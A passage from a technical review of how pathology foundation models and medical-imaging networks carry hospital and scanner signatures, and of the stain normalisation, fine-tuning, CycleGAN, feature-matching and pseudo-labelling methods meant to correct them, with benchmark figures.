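| Average of all ten | 75.2 | 83.2 | 8.0 |

On average, models given a handful of labels per class scored only 8 points below models given the full training sets. Part of that difference comes from the method, since averaging features is cruder than training a classifier. The ranking also changed. Midnight-12k came fourth of ten with all the labels and last with few, so a hospital with little data should not choose a model by its score on large datasets.

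*Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* found that CONCH, a model trained on tissue images paired with captions, did best overall on whole slides, but its lead shrank when data were scarce or the condition was rare.

Pretraining may add nothing when there are very many labels. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models for computational pathology* (Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues, 2026) cites a prostate cancer study by Mulliqi and colleagues with more than 100,000 biopsies from 7,342 patients. In that study, classifiers built on UNI and Virchow2 generalised no better than networks trained end to end for the task. This fits what Raghu and colleagues found with ImageNet. Pretraining helps hospitals with few labels most, but they are also the least able to check what else the features contain.

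### Hospital signatures

Self-supervised training teaches a network to encode whatever recurs in its images. This includes tissue types, but also the tint of a laboratory's stain and the sharpness of its scanner. Recolouring the image copies used in training removes some of this laboratory-specific information, but far from all of it.

In June 2026, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues at the Berlin research institute BIFOLD and its partners published a benchmark called PathoROB in *Nature Communications* to measure how much models' features still depend on the hospital an image came from. It contains about 100,000 tissue patches of 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. They found robustness deficits in all 20 foundation models they tested. Simple classifiers could identify a patch's hospital from the models' features with 88 to 98% accuracy.

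PathoROB's main measure is its robustness index. For each tile, a program finds the $k$ tiles with the most similar features, leaving out those from the same slide. It then counts two kinds of neighbour. $SO$ is the number with the *same* biology from an*other* hospital, and $OS$ is the number with *other* biology from the *same* hospital. The program adds up both counts over all tiles and computes

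$$RI = \frac{\sum_i SO_i}{\sum_i (SO_i + OS_i)}.$$

Suppose the 11 nearest neighbours of a tumour tile from hospital A are seven tumour tiles from A, three tumour tiles from B and one healthy tile from A. The index ignores the first seven because they share both tissue type and hospital with the original tile, so either could explain why they are close. Of the remaining four, three share only its tissue type and one shares only its hospital, which gives an index of 3/4, or 0.75. An index of 1 means that these tiles cluster by biology, and 0 means that they cluster by hospital.

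De Jong proposed an earlier index with the same name in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. This index divides the number of neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same hospital, so it can exceed 1, and its values are not comparable with PathoROB's.

Camelyon, one of PathoROB's datasets, contains lymph-node tiles from breast cancer patients at Dutch hospitals. On this dataset, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, measured an index of 0.806 for Virchow2 but only 0.019 for Phikon-v2. Even so, a classifier that used Phikon-v2's features and copied the label of the nearest tiles told tumour from healthy tissue with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.954. Most of a tile's neighbours came from its own hospital and showed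 the same tissue, so the classifier did well as long as that hospital had supplied examples of both kinds.

DINOv2-B, a network trained on ordinary photographs, scored 0.919 on the same tumour task. Its robustness index was 0.561, higher than those of 12 of the 20 pathology models. Training on tissue had made those 12 better at finding tumours, some only slightly and others clearly, but also more sensitive to which hospital an image came from.

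The index has weaknesses of its own. Grisi and colleagues point out that it ignores distance, so a near miss counts the same as a wide one. It also leaves out every tile that has no informative neighbour among its nearest $k$. On Camelyon, between 10 and 46% of tiles counted, depending on the model, and the score for UNI2-h rested on only 13% of them. They therefore propose a margin that gives every tile a value. For each tile they take the average distance $d_{SO}$ to the five nearest $SO$ tiles and the average distance $d_{OS}$ to the five nearest $OS$ tiles, and compute

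$$\frac{d_{OS} - d_{SO}}{d_{OS} + d_{SO}}.$$

A negative value means that the hospital matters more than the biology for that tile. GenBio-PathFM had the smallest share of Camelyon tiles at or below zero (9%), and Hibou-L had the largest (99%). Even a model with a good average can have some tiles, and presumably some patients, for which the hospital matters more than the disease.

### From signatures to wrong diagnoses

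A hospital signature does harm when a classifier relies on it. In one of PathoROB's examples, a classifier confidently labeled a plainly malignant patch normal because it had learned to associate the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

De Jong's earlier study examined such errors using 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five centres, and a classifier that gave each patch the most common label among its nearest neighbours. For each wrong answer, the study checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. If the centre did not matter, a fifth of them would have come from the patch's own centre. With Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

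Grisi and colleagues ran a PathoROB test that gradually strengthens the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training data, until the hospital alone is enough to predict the label. Zech and colleagues used the same idea when they shifted pneumonia cases from one hospital to another. In the PathoROB test, performance fell as the link grew stronger, and models with a larger margin lost less. The rank correlation between margin and retained performance was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the three datasets for test images from the training hospitals. It was between 0.64 and 0.85 for images from other centres, where other differences between centres also affect performance.

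The loss also appeared in models that turn a whole slide into one set of features. On prostate biopsies from two centres, the two most robust of four such models lost about 7% and 8% of their above-chance performance over the experiment, while TITAN lost 19% and Prov-GigaPath 25%.

### One slide on five scanners

Hospitals differ in their scanners, staining, tissue preparation and patients, so a comparison between hospitals can't isolate the effect of any one of these. Scanning the same slides on several machines isolates the effect of the scanner.

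Thiringer and colleagues at the Karolinska Institute took one breast cancer slide from each of 384 patients at a Stockholm hospital. They scanned each slide on five scanners, two of them the same model, from three manufacturers, which produced 1,920 images. They tested the 13 tissue models and the ImageNet network as feature extractors. For each extractor, they trained classifiers to predict tumour grade and three routine markers used to choose treatment, using breast cancer slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public US collection. They repeated the training ten times on different splits of the data and ran every classifier on the images from all five scanners.

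AUC was similar across scanners for most models and tasks, except in grading, where images from one low-magnification scanner gave consistently lower AUC with most extractors.

The classifications were much less stable. The researchers treated the five scanners as five raters of the same slides and measured their agreement by Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P$ is the share of scanner pairs that agree and $P_e$ the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement. The values ran from about 0.4, for Phikon-v2 on the marker HER2, to 0.85, for CONCHv1.5 on the oestrogen receptor.

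The predicted probabilities also shifted systematically between most pairs of scanners, though hardly at all between the two machines of the same model. All five machines had scanned the same patients, so the true share with each tumour grade was the same for every machine. If the probabilities from one machine are systematically higher than those from another, at most one of them can be well calibrated.

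The features also differed between scanners. The researchers checked whether a slide's closest match among the images from another scanner was the same slide. For one pair of scanners, it was in 81.8% of cases with CONCHv1.5 but only 25.8% with Phikon-v2. The ImageNet network was poor at finding the right slide. It gave the smallest distances between two scans of one slide, but this doesn't show robustness, because it placed all slides close together.

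A model's size and age did not predict its stability. CONCH and CONCHv1.5 were the most stable overall, but other models performed better on the clinical tasks. H0-mini, a small model trained to imitate H-Optimus-0 and to resist differences between scanners, gave consistent predictions across scanners more often than H-Optimus-0 did, but its predicted probabilities still changed.

Virchow2 was among the best models on Camelyon but among the least stable across the Stockholm scanners, probably because the two studies test different things. PathoROB measures whether a large difference, such as tumour against healthy tissue, outweighs the effect of the hospital. The Stockholm test measures whether a model can still tell one breast cancer from another after a change of scanner, and those differences are smaller. Grisi and colleagues saw something similar in whole-slide models. When they replaced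 a coarse label for prostate biopsies with six grades of cancer, the typical margin turned negative for all four models, although they had also changed the set of biopsies.

### How AUC can hold while diagnoses change

PathoROB found hospital signatures that cause misdiagnoses, and the Stockholm study found AUC almost unaffected by the scanner. The two results are compatible, and a simplified model shows why. Suppose that changing to scanner $s$ adds the same vector $\delta_s$ to the features $f_i$ of every slide $i$. The classifier's weighted sum becomes

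$$z_i = w \cdot f_i + b + w \cdot \delta_s.$$

The last term is the same for every slide from that scanner, so it raises or lowers all their scores without changing their order, and the AUC for that scanner stays the same. If the term is −0.8, slides with probabilities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30 get 0.80, 0.40 and 0.16 instead. With a threshold of 0.5, the second slide changes category even though the ranking is the same. Real shifts are less uniform, which would explain the lower AUC for grading on one machine.

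The size of $w \cdot \delta_s$ depends on the training data. If hospital and diagnosis are unrelated in that data, relying on the hospital does not lower the training loss, so training does not systematically push the weights to pick up the signature. If nearly all tumours come from one hospital, a large $w \cdot \delta$ lowers the loss, and the hospital can determine the prediction even when the patient's tissue plainly shows something else. PathoROB's shortcut test deliberately creates this link between hospital and diagnosis. The Stockholm classifiers were trained on a collection from more than 40 sites, which makes it harder for them to use one site as a proxy for a diagnosis.

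The test data also differ, because the Stockholm study used every scanner on the same patients. Knowing which scanner was used therefore did not help predict who was ill, whereas knowing the hospital did in the pneumonia study.

A hospital that installs a model built on frozen features should expect to reset the model's threshold, even if an outside test has confirmed the AUC. Resetting it helps if the scores have all shifted in the same direction, but does little if the classifier has learned to recognise which hospital an image came from.

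### Attempted repairs

The oldest remedy is stain normalisation, which recolours all images to a common standard before they enter the model. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* found that traces of the source hospital remain after normalisation. These traces appear along many directions in feature space, so no single colour correction removes them.

Other methods keep the foundation model frozen and correct its features afterwards. *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026) trains a small adapter on the frozen features adversarially: a second network is trained to predict the hospital, and the adapter is trained to make that prediction fail. The hospital became much harder to predict, while disease classification was as good or better. The PathoROB team tried several corrections of this kind and found that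 they substantially reduced hospital-driven errors but did not eliminate them.

A more thorough repair changes the foundation model itself. SPECTRA, the adapter method from *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias*, uses a public dataset of 46 human tissue types, prepared with 13 staining recipes and scanned on seven machines. The dataset records which tiles show the same spot, so SPECTRA can train on pairs of tiles that differ only in how a laboratory made the image. It takes 900 spots under two conditions. For a tile $i$ from one condition, the network has to pick out the same spot among the 900 tiles from the other. In its basic form, the loss is

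$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{900} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the features of tile $i$ and candidate $j$, and $\tau = 0.07$ controls how sharply the loss separates them. All 900 candidates come from the same scanner and the same stain, so recognising either one doesn't help. The network has to attend to the tissue.

The robustness index rose for all seven models the SPECTRA team treated, including from 0.470 to 0.836 for Phikon-v2 and from 0.861 to 0.909 for Virchow2. The team had used the index to decide when to stop training, so those gains somewhat overstate the improvement. Average AUC over 38 slide-level tasks, a more independent measure, also rose for every model, by 0.009 to 0.038.

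Calibration moved in the opposite direction in four of the seven models. On one set of tiles from TCGA, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5 points on average. The models may have lost either a shortcut that had inflated their scores or useful biological information, but the experiments don't show which.

Filiot and colleagues, at the company Waiv, fine-tuned ten models and raised the average index from 0.72 to 0.87. Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's features for the Camelyon tiles clustered by hospital. Afterwards they clustered by tumour and healthy tissue, even though the fine-tuning had used no images from those hospitals. In Waiv's results, calibration error fell in five models and rose in the other five, although the company describes the gains as free of any trade-off. Two of the ten fine-tuned models are public. As of September 2026 Waiv had not published how the method works,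 so nobody else can apply it to a different model.

The calibration scores in both studies come from tests within ordinary datasets, so they don't show how far a patient's probability moves between two scanners, the problem the Stockholm study found. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, tried a simpler method that needs no paired slides. They trained an adapter on heavily distorted images and found fewer traces of the source dataset in the features.

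### Making the final score robust

The most convincing fix so far is applied to the classifier that makes the prediction. Henriksen and colleagues in Oslo trained models on eight sets of foundation-model features to predict survival in colorectal cancer, using 7,777 slide images from 2,250 patients. They then tested the models on about 2,900 patients from a clinical trial. Each patient had one slide prepared and scanned in Britain and another stained in Norway and scanned on up to five machines.

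With ordinary training, two images of the same patient's tumour received the same prognosis, good or poor, in 75 to 91% of cases, depending on the foundation model. A simple classifier could also identify the scanner from the features almost without error.

The Oslo team then added two terms to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(L_{\text{features}} + L_{\text{score}}).$$

$L_{\text{features}}$ makes the features of the same tissue more similar across two scanners, much as SPECTRA does. $L_{\text{score}}$ is the squared difference between the final scores for the two scans, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of consistency relative to accuracy. Agreement rose above 93% for six of the eight foundation models. Accuracy matters too, because a model could reach perfect agreement by giving every patient the same score. Seven of the eight models became significantly better at ranking patients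 by survival.

The team repeated the experiment on another task, predicting whether an early bowel cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. With Virchow2's features, AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.73 and agreement from 80% to 97%.

Most of the gain in consistency came from $L_{\text{score}}$. $L_{\text{features}}$ alone brought modest and uneven improvements, which may explain the limited gains from ScanGen, an earlier method based on a similar comparison of features (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025, *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*). Small differences between scanners that remain in the features can grow again in later layers if they help to predict the training labels.

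The Oslo method has drawbacks for a hospital with few cases. It requires scans of the training slides from at least two machines, though an artificially distorted copy can replace the second scan, as the team did for one group of patients. The best value of $\lambda$ ranged from 7.5 to 150 depending on the foundation model and the task, and too high a value reduced accuracy, so a developer needs extra labelled cases to choose it. *HERO* (2026) notes that most robustness tests still use single tiles, and that the field lacks tests of whole slides on real clinical predictions across institutions. The Oslo work provides such tests, but only for colorectal cancer.

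A small hospital can take a much cheaper approach by including a few slides with varied staining in its training set. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft tissue tumours, a rare and varied group, with controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several foundation models performed fairly well despite these changes, particularly when the training set included such slides.

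A hospital about to replace its scanner can also repeat the Stockholm comparison by scanning some archived slides on both machines. This needs no labels and shows how many patients would change category, but it can't show which machine's result is correct.

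## Matching a new hospital's unlabelled images to the training images

The Oslo method needs scans of the same tissue from two machines. A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere rarely has such pairs. It has an archive of its own unlabelled scans, and often a public or licensed copy of the labelled images that the developer used. Unsupervised domain adaptation uses both collections, which show different patients, and is meant to make the labels useful for the hospital's own scans.

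Many methods train the network on a loss with two parts:

$$L = L_{\text{cls}}(x_s, y_s) + \lambda\, L_{\text{adapt}}(x_s, x_t).$$

$L_{\text{cls}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on labelled source images. $L_{\text{adapt}}$ measures some mismatch between source and target images and needs no target labels. $\lambda$ sets how much the mismatch counts. If it is zero, the network ignores the target images. If it is very high, the network can lower the loss by making all images look alike, including those of healthy and ill patients. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) expressed ten published algorithms in this form and ran each with $\lambda$ at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

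A score for an adapted model means little without two others, one from a model that trained on source images alone and one from a model that trained on labelled target images. Shirokikh, Kurmukov and colleagues (2025), in *M3DA*, a benchmark for outlining organs and tumours in three-dimensional scans, combine the three into one figure:

$$\text{gap closed} = 100 \times \frac{\text{adapted} - \text{unadapted}}{\text{target-trained} - \text{unadapted}}.$$

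A network trained on ordinary CT scans had a Dice overlap of 0.133 on simulated low-dose CT, and one trained on labelled low-dose scans had 0.814. An adapted network reached 0.699, which closes 83% of the gap. A negative percentage would mean that adaptation made the network worse.

### Standardising the images

The simplest methods change the images before training and leave the loss as it is. MRI brightness has no fixed unit, so the same brain can come out brighter on one machine than on another. A program can subtract each scan's mean brightness $\mu$ and divide by its standard deviation $\sigma$:

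$$x' = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

This removes overall differences in brightness and contrast. Histogram matching goes further and gives one scan the whole brightness distribution of another. If $F_S$ and $F_T$ are the cumulative distributions of the two, then

$$x' = F_T^{-1}(F_S(x)),$$

so a point brighter than 70% of its own scan gets the brightness at the 70th percentile of the reference. The method assumes that both scans contain the same mix of tissues. If one has more air or more fat in the frame, some tissue gets the wrong brightness. In M3DA, histogram matching raised Dice from 0.032 to 0.331 when a model moved from MRI to CT, but lowered it from 0.228 to 0.133 when a model for lung nodules moved from CT with injected contrast to CT without. Over eight shifts it closed −1.1% of the gap.

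Stain normalisation does a similar job for tissue slides. Pathologists usually colour tissue with two dyes, one blue-purple and one pink, whose exact shades vary between laboratories. For each pixel, a program takes the light intensity $I$ in red, green and blue, compares it with the intensity $I_0$ of clear glass, and solves

$$-\log_{10}(I/I_0) = S\,c.$$

The matrix $S$ holds the laboratory's two dye colours, and $c$ holds the amount of each dye at a given pixel. The program replaces $S$ with a reference laboratory's matrix, $S_{\text{ref}}$, and computes the new colour, $I' = I_0\,10^{-S_{\text{ref}}\,c}$. The tissue keeps its dye amounts and takes on the reference colours. *Deep learning for unsupervised domain adaptation in medical imaging* (Kumari and Singh, 2023) lists Camelyon17, a common dataset for hospital shifts of this kind, with 1,399 lymph-node slides from five Dutch centres.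 Recolouring cannot correct differences in sharpness or section thickness, which may be why foundation models still encode which hospital a recoloured slide came from.

ComBat, which statisticians developed for gene-expression data, corrects measurements instead of pixels. The measurements may be the thickness of the cortex in several brain regions, or the features that a network computes. ComBat models measurement $v$ of patient $j$ at hospital $i$ as

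$$y_{ijv} = \alpha_v + X_{ij}\beta_v + \gamma_{iv} + \delta_{iv}\,\varepsilon_{ijv}.$$

Here $\alpha_v$ is the overall average, $X_{ij}$ holds patient details such as age and sex, $\gamma_{iv}$ is the hospital's offset, $\delta_{iv}$ its spread, and $\varepsilon_{ijv}$ what remains. The corrected value is

$$y^*_{ijv} = \frac{y_{ijv} - \alpha_v - X_{ij}\beta_v - \gamma_{iv}}{\delta_{iv}} + \alpha_v + X_{ij}\beta_v.$$

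Suppose the model predicts a cortical thickness of 2.40 mm at a patient's age, and the new hospital's scanner reads 0.10 mm too low with 1.25 times the usual spread. ComBat corrects a reading of 2.20 mm to (2.20 − 2.40 + 0.10)/1.25 + 2.40, or 2.32 mm. A small hospital has too few scans to estimate the offset and spread of each measurement well, so ComBat pulls these estimates towards the hospital's average across all measurements.

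ComBat corrects for acquisition shift, but its correction is wrong when the hospitals' patients differ in ways that $X_{ij}$ leaves out. For example, a hospital without labels cannot supply the diagnosis. Mount Sinai and Indiana had very different pneumonia rates, so without diagnoses ComBat would treat part of the effect of pneumonia as a hospital effect and subtract it.

Hospitals also frame their scans differently. Lee, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Domain Shift in Multi-source CT-Scan Classification via Input-Space Standardization*, cropped chest CTs from four hospitals to the lungs and picked eight slices from each scan at fixed percentiles of lung area. The average distance between the hospitals' typical features for COVID-19 scans was 1.06 without these steps, 3.49 with cropping alone and 0.87 with both. These distances are only roughly comparable, because each comes from a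 separately trained network with its own scale, but they don't support cropping alone. The team had labels from all four hospitals, but neither cropping nor slice selection needs them.

### Translating images with CycleGAN

Rescaling can't turn one type of MRI into another, because fluid is dark on a T1 scan and bright on a T2 scan, while other tissues change by different amounts. CycleGAN, a pair of image-generating networks, can learn this conversion from unpaired scans.

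A generator $G$ turns a source image $a$ into an image in the target style. A second network, the discriminator $D$, outputs the probability that an image is a real target image $b$. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise

$$\mathbb{E}_b[\log D(b)] + \mathbb{E}_a[\log(1 - D(G(a)))],$$

and adjusts the generator to raise $D(G(a))$. Nothing in this formula requires $G(a)$ to show the same patient as $a$. CycleGAN therefore trains another generator, $F$, for the reverse direction and adds the penalty $|F(G(a)) - a|$, which is zero if the round trip restores the original. The developer then translates every labelled source scan, keeps its labels, and trains an ordinary network on the results. The hospital's own scans go into that network unchanged.

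The crossMoDA challenge tested this approach on a benign tumour of the hearing and balance nerve. Radiologists usually follow these tumours on T1 scans with an injected contrast agent. T2 scans avoid the injection and are about ten times more cost-efficient. In the first edition, the organisers gave each team 105 labelled T1 scans and 105 unlabelled T2 scans from one London centre, then tested the programs on T2 scans of 137 other patients. The *CrossMoDA 2021 challenge* (2022) paper reports that the winner had a median Dice score of 0.870 for the tumour and 0.857 for the cochlea, the hearing organ. A fully supervised model scored 0.925 and 0.877. The results table has no unadapted model, but Shirokikh and colleagues estimate that the top teams closed up to 97% of the gap between such a model and full supervision.

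They also think the task made the methods look more effective than they were. The tumour and the cochlea always lie in the same small region, and teams could improve their scores without any adaptation by keeping only the largest connected outline. On the broader tasks in M3DA, a two-dimensional CycleGAN closed 30.2% of the gap and a three-dimensional one closed 9.5%.

*crossMoDA Challenge* (Wijethilake, Dorent and colleagues, 2025) describes how the 2022 edition added a second centre, in Tilburg. All twelve teams used image translation, but their median tumour Dice ran from 0.156 to 0.873, so using this technique guarantees very little. In 2023 the organisers added routine scans from ten British sites. The 2021 winner, which had been adapted to London scans, did clearly worse on the new data and got many outlines badly wrong. Each new hospital therefore has to be treated as a new target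 for adaptation.

The 2023 winner translated the labelled scans into the style of each site separately. Its tumour Dice was 0.871 on the full mixed test set. On the original London scans it was 0.886, compared with 0.870 for the 2021 winner. On the London and Tilburg scans, however, its cochlea score was 0.849, lower than the 2022 winner's 0.876. Wijethilake and colleagues suspect that this was due to the 2023 rules, under which teams also had to divide the tumour into two parts.

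#### Lesions that appear or vanish

The discriminator compares whole collections of images, which creates a risk to patients. If the target collection contains no tumours, any translated image with a tumour is easy to recognise as artificial, so training pushes the generator to erase tumours. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) showed this in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, using 1,700 slices from simulated brain MRIs. They trained CycleGANs to turn FLAIR MRIs into T1 MRIs. The share of source slices with a tumour stayed at half, while the share in the target collection ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They then translated 300 unseen slices and ran a tumour classifier on the output.

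The classifier marked more translated slices as having a tumour when the target collection contained more tumours, whether or not the original slices had one. The classifier was right only 80% of the time, but the example images show the same trend. The round-trip penalty did not prevent this. A generator can store a faint pattern in the translated image, which its partner uses to rebuild the missing tumour. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, describes CycleGAN storing source features in this hidden form. A simpler network, trained on pairs of scans from the same patients with a penalty on each pixel's error, distorted the images least, but a hospital without such pairs can't use it.

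Screening archives are target collections with almost no tumours. About 1% of the women in an English breast screening archive have cancer, while a developer's training set may contain a far larger share. When a CycleGAN trains on both, it can lower its loss by removing cancers from the training images it translates.

Cohen and colleagues advise doctors not to read translated images, but do not object to using them for training. However, if the generator removes a tumour that the label still marks, the next network trains on a wrong label. To discourage this, winning crossMoDA teams gave the generator an extra output that outlines the tumour and the cochlea, and penalised translations that lose them. This protects only structures outlined on the source scans, so a second, unlabelled disease can still disappear.

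Image translation addresses acquisition shift, especially when the differences are large. It requires similar disease rates in both collections, because a difference in prevalence can make it add or remove lesions.

### Matching features

Other methods leave the images unchanged and change the network so that it produces similar features for source and target images. They need a measure of how far apart the two sets of features are.

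Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is one such measure. It uses a kernel $k$, a function that is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart, such as $k(u,v) = \exp(-\lVert u-v\rVert^2/2)$. For source features $f_s$ and target features $f_t$,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(f_s, f_s')] + \mathbb{E}[k(f_t, f_t')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(f_s, f_t)].$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each set, and the last is the similarity between the two sets. If a network has a single feature, with values 0 and 1 for two source images and 2 and 3 for two target images, the average similarity is 0.80 within each set and 0.22 between them, so MMD² is 1.16. If training moves the target features to 1 and 2, MMD² falls to 0.43, and at 0 and 1 it is zero. The training program computes MMD² for each small batch of images and uses it as $L_{\text{adapt}}$.

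Domain-adversarial training (DANN) replaces the formula with a second classifier. This domain classifier receives the features and outputs $d$, the probability that the image came from the target hospital. With $t = 1$ for target images and $t = 0$ for source images, its loss is

$$L_{\text{dom}} = -\left[\,t\log d + (1-t)\log(1-d)\,\right].$$

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was almost never wrong. DANN trains such a classifier and at the same time changes the features so that it fails. If $\theta_d$ are the domain classifier's weights, $\theta_f$ the weights that produce the features and $\eta$ the step size, each batch brings two updates:

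$$\theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \eta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{dom}}}{\partial \theta_d}, \qquad \theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{cls}}}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{dom}}}{\partial \theta_f}\right).$$

The first update improves the domain classifier. The second improves the diagnosis and, because of the minus sign before $\lambda$, worsens the domain classifier. Developers implement the sign with a gradient reversal layer between the features and the domain classifier. The layer passes features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back, so one ordinary training step performs both updates. In the common objective, $L_{\text{adapt}}$ is $-L_{\text{dom}}$. Training has succeeded when $d$ stays near 0.5 for every image and $L_{\text{dom}}$ stays near 0.69.

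Both methods take labelled source images and unlabelled target images and return one network for both hospitals. *Mitigating the Influence of Domain Shift in Skin Lesion Classification* (Chamarthi, Maron and colleagues, 2023) compared them and six other methods on telling melanoma from harmless moles. The source was 4,699 images from one public collection, all of patients over 30 with lesions on the body. Of the ten target sets, three came from the same collection and seven from two others. Eight differed from the source in the patients' age group or in body site, and the other two differed only in collection. Each model's score was its AUPRC, the area under the curve of positive predictive value against sensitivity. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of melanomas among the images.

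| Target set | Melanomas | Not adapted | MMD (DAN) | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona, over 30, body | 1,918 of 4,639 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Barcelona, 30 or under, body | 71 of 879 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Source collection, head and neck | 99 of 220 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Source collection, 30 or under, body | 25 of 557 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

DANN beat the unadapted network on all ten sets. DAN, which uses MMD, did slightly better than the unadapted network on eight sets and slightly worse on two. DAN's weaker results don't show that MMD itself is worse, because JAN, an extension that matches features and predictions jointly, did about as well as DANN on most sets. The comparison included no model trained on target labels, so it is unclear how much of the gap to such a model these gains closed.

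The eight methods did worst on two of the three sets of younger patients, scoring between 0.11 and 0.18, against 0.14 and 0.15 without adaptation. These sets held only 25 and 37 melanomas, so the scores depend heavily on chance. Chamarthi and colleagues also note that melanomas in children often lack the typical signs seen in adults. This is a manifestation shift, and matching the overall distribution of features can't teach a network what an unfamiliar form of the disease looks like.

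DANN's two opposed updates may also never converge, especially on small datasets. Even if the domain classifier performs at chance, the two sets of features may not match. In the *CrossMoDA 2021 challenge*, the teams that relied on gradient reversal came last, although the method had done much better on skin images. A change of MRI type reverses the contrast between tissues, which is probably too large a difference to correct in the features alone.

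Feature matching suits acquisition shift and moderate population shift. If the disease rates differ, an exact match forces the features of some healthy patients to match those of ill ones. Researchers have proved that exact matching can then raise the error at the target hospital.

### Training on the model's own predictions

A third group of methods uses the model's output on target images. In pseudo-labelling, a network trained on the source images predicts labels for every target image. The developer keeps the predictions whose probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.9, as labels, then continues training on the labelled source images and the pseudo-labelled target images together. The developer can repeat the cycle, using the improved network to produce new pseudo-labels each time.

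Pseudo-labelling fails when the first predictions are wrong, because training then reinforces the mistakes. At its old threshold, the NIH chest X-ray network missed nearly every oedema case at Stanford, so pseudo-labels would have marked those patients as healthy. The network still ranked patients fairly well by likelihood of oedema, so correcting the threshold first would have produced far better pseudo-labels. Pseudo-labels therefore suit small acquisition shifts but become unreliable when disease prevalence or annotation practice changes.

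Entropy minimisation skips the threshold. For a prediction $p$, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p),$$

which is 0.69 at $p = 0.5$, 0.67 at 0.6 and 0.33 at 0.9. With the average entropy on target images as $L_{\text{adapt}}$, training moves uncertain predictions towards 0 or 1. An ill patient at 0.4 tends to move towards 0, which is the wrong way. A network could also reach zero entropy by giving every patient the same confident answer, and only the loss on source labels holds it back. Tent relies on the same quantity during use, with no source images to hold it back.

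Self-ensembling keeps two copies of the network. The second copy's weights are a running average of the first's, which makes its predictions steadier. Both copies receive the same target scan with different random distortions, and $L_{\text{adapt}}$ penalises the difference between their predictions.

All three need a starting model that is right more often than not. In M3DA, a network trained on MRI and tested on CT without adaptation had a Dice of 0.032, and entropy minimisation raised it only to 0.140. This is why the leading teams in crossMoDA translated the images first, trained on the translations, and only then made pseudo-labels for the real T2 scans.

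### How much of the gap the methods close

Shirokikh and colleagues ran more than ten methods on the same eight shifts with the same network design. They also tested plain augmentation, which randomly changes the brightness, contrast, noise, sharpness or scale of the source images during training and needs no images from the target hospital. The figures are the average percentage of the gap closed.

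| Method | Alone | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation only | | 51.9 |
| CycleGAN, three-dimensional | 9.5 | 34.1 |
| CycleGAN, two-dimensional | 30.2 | 45.5 |
| DANN | 36.2 | 54.9 |
| Self-ensembling | 51.7 | 60.1 |
| Entropy minimisation | 28.5 | 62.0 |

Augmentation alone performed better than any adaptation method alone. The best combination of augmentation and adaptation scored ten points higher than augmentation alone, but adding CycleGAN to augmentation lowered the score. Foundation models were no substitute. Of two that were fine-tuned on the source labels, one closed 7.4% of the performance gap and the other widened it by 1.0%.

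The averages hide a difference between kinds of shift, which shows in the Dice scores for the best combination.

| Shift | Not adapted | Augmentation only | With entropy minimisation | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI to CT, 15 organs | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| CT to MRI, 15 organs | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| CT to simulated low-dose CT, 15 organs | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
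| CT with to without contrast, lung nodules | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| MRI with to without contrast, brain tumours | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Brain MRI, new field strength | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Brain MRI, new manufacturer | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Brain MRI, both | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

For a new scanner of the same type, the case most hospitals face, augmentation recovered most of the lost performance, and entropy minimisation added almost nothing. Adaptation was useful in moves between MRI and CT. The difference was larger for CycleGAN. With augmentation, it raised Dice from 0.10 to 0.46 in the move from CT to MRI, but lowered it from 0.91 to 0.87 for a new field strength. No method helped much with brain tumours scanned without contrast. The injected agent brightens parts of a tumour, and if the plain scan doesn't show a boundary, matching won't reveal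 it.

For yes-or-no diagnoses, the best evidence across hospitals comes from Xiong and colleagues, who tested eleven transfers covering Alzheimer's disease on MRI, pneumonia on chest X-rays and glaucoma on two kinds of eye image. In one transfer between two phases of the same Alzheimer's study, the unadapted network had a balanced accuracy of 88.2%, and the network trained on the target data had 90.9%. MMD reached 88.0%, a pseudo-label method 89.5%, DANN 90.0% and AD2A, a method for brain MRI, 92.1%. Most of these scores varied by two to four points between test rounds, so the differences among the general methods may be due to chance.

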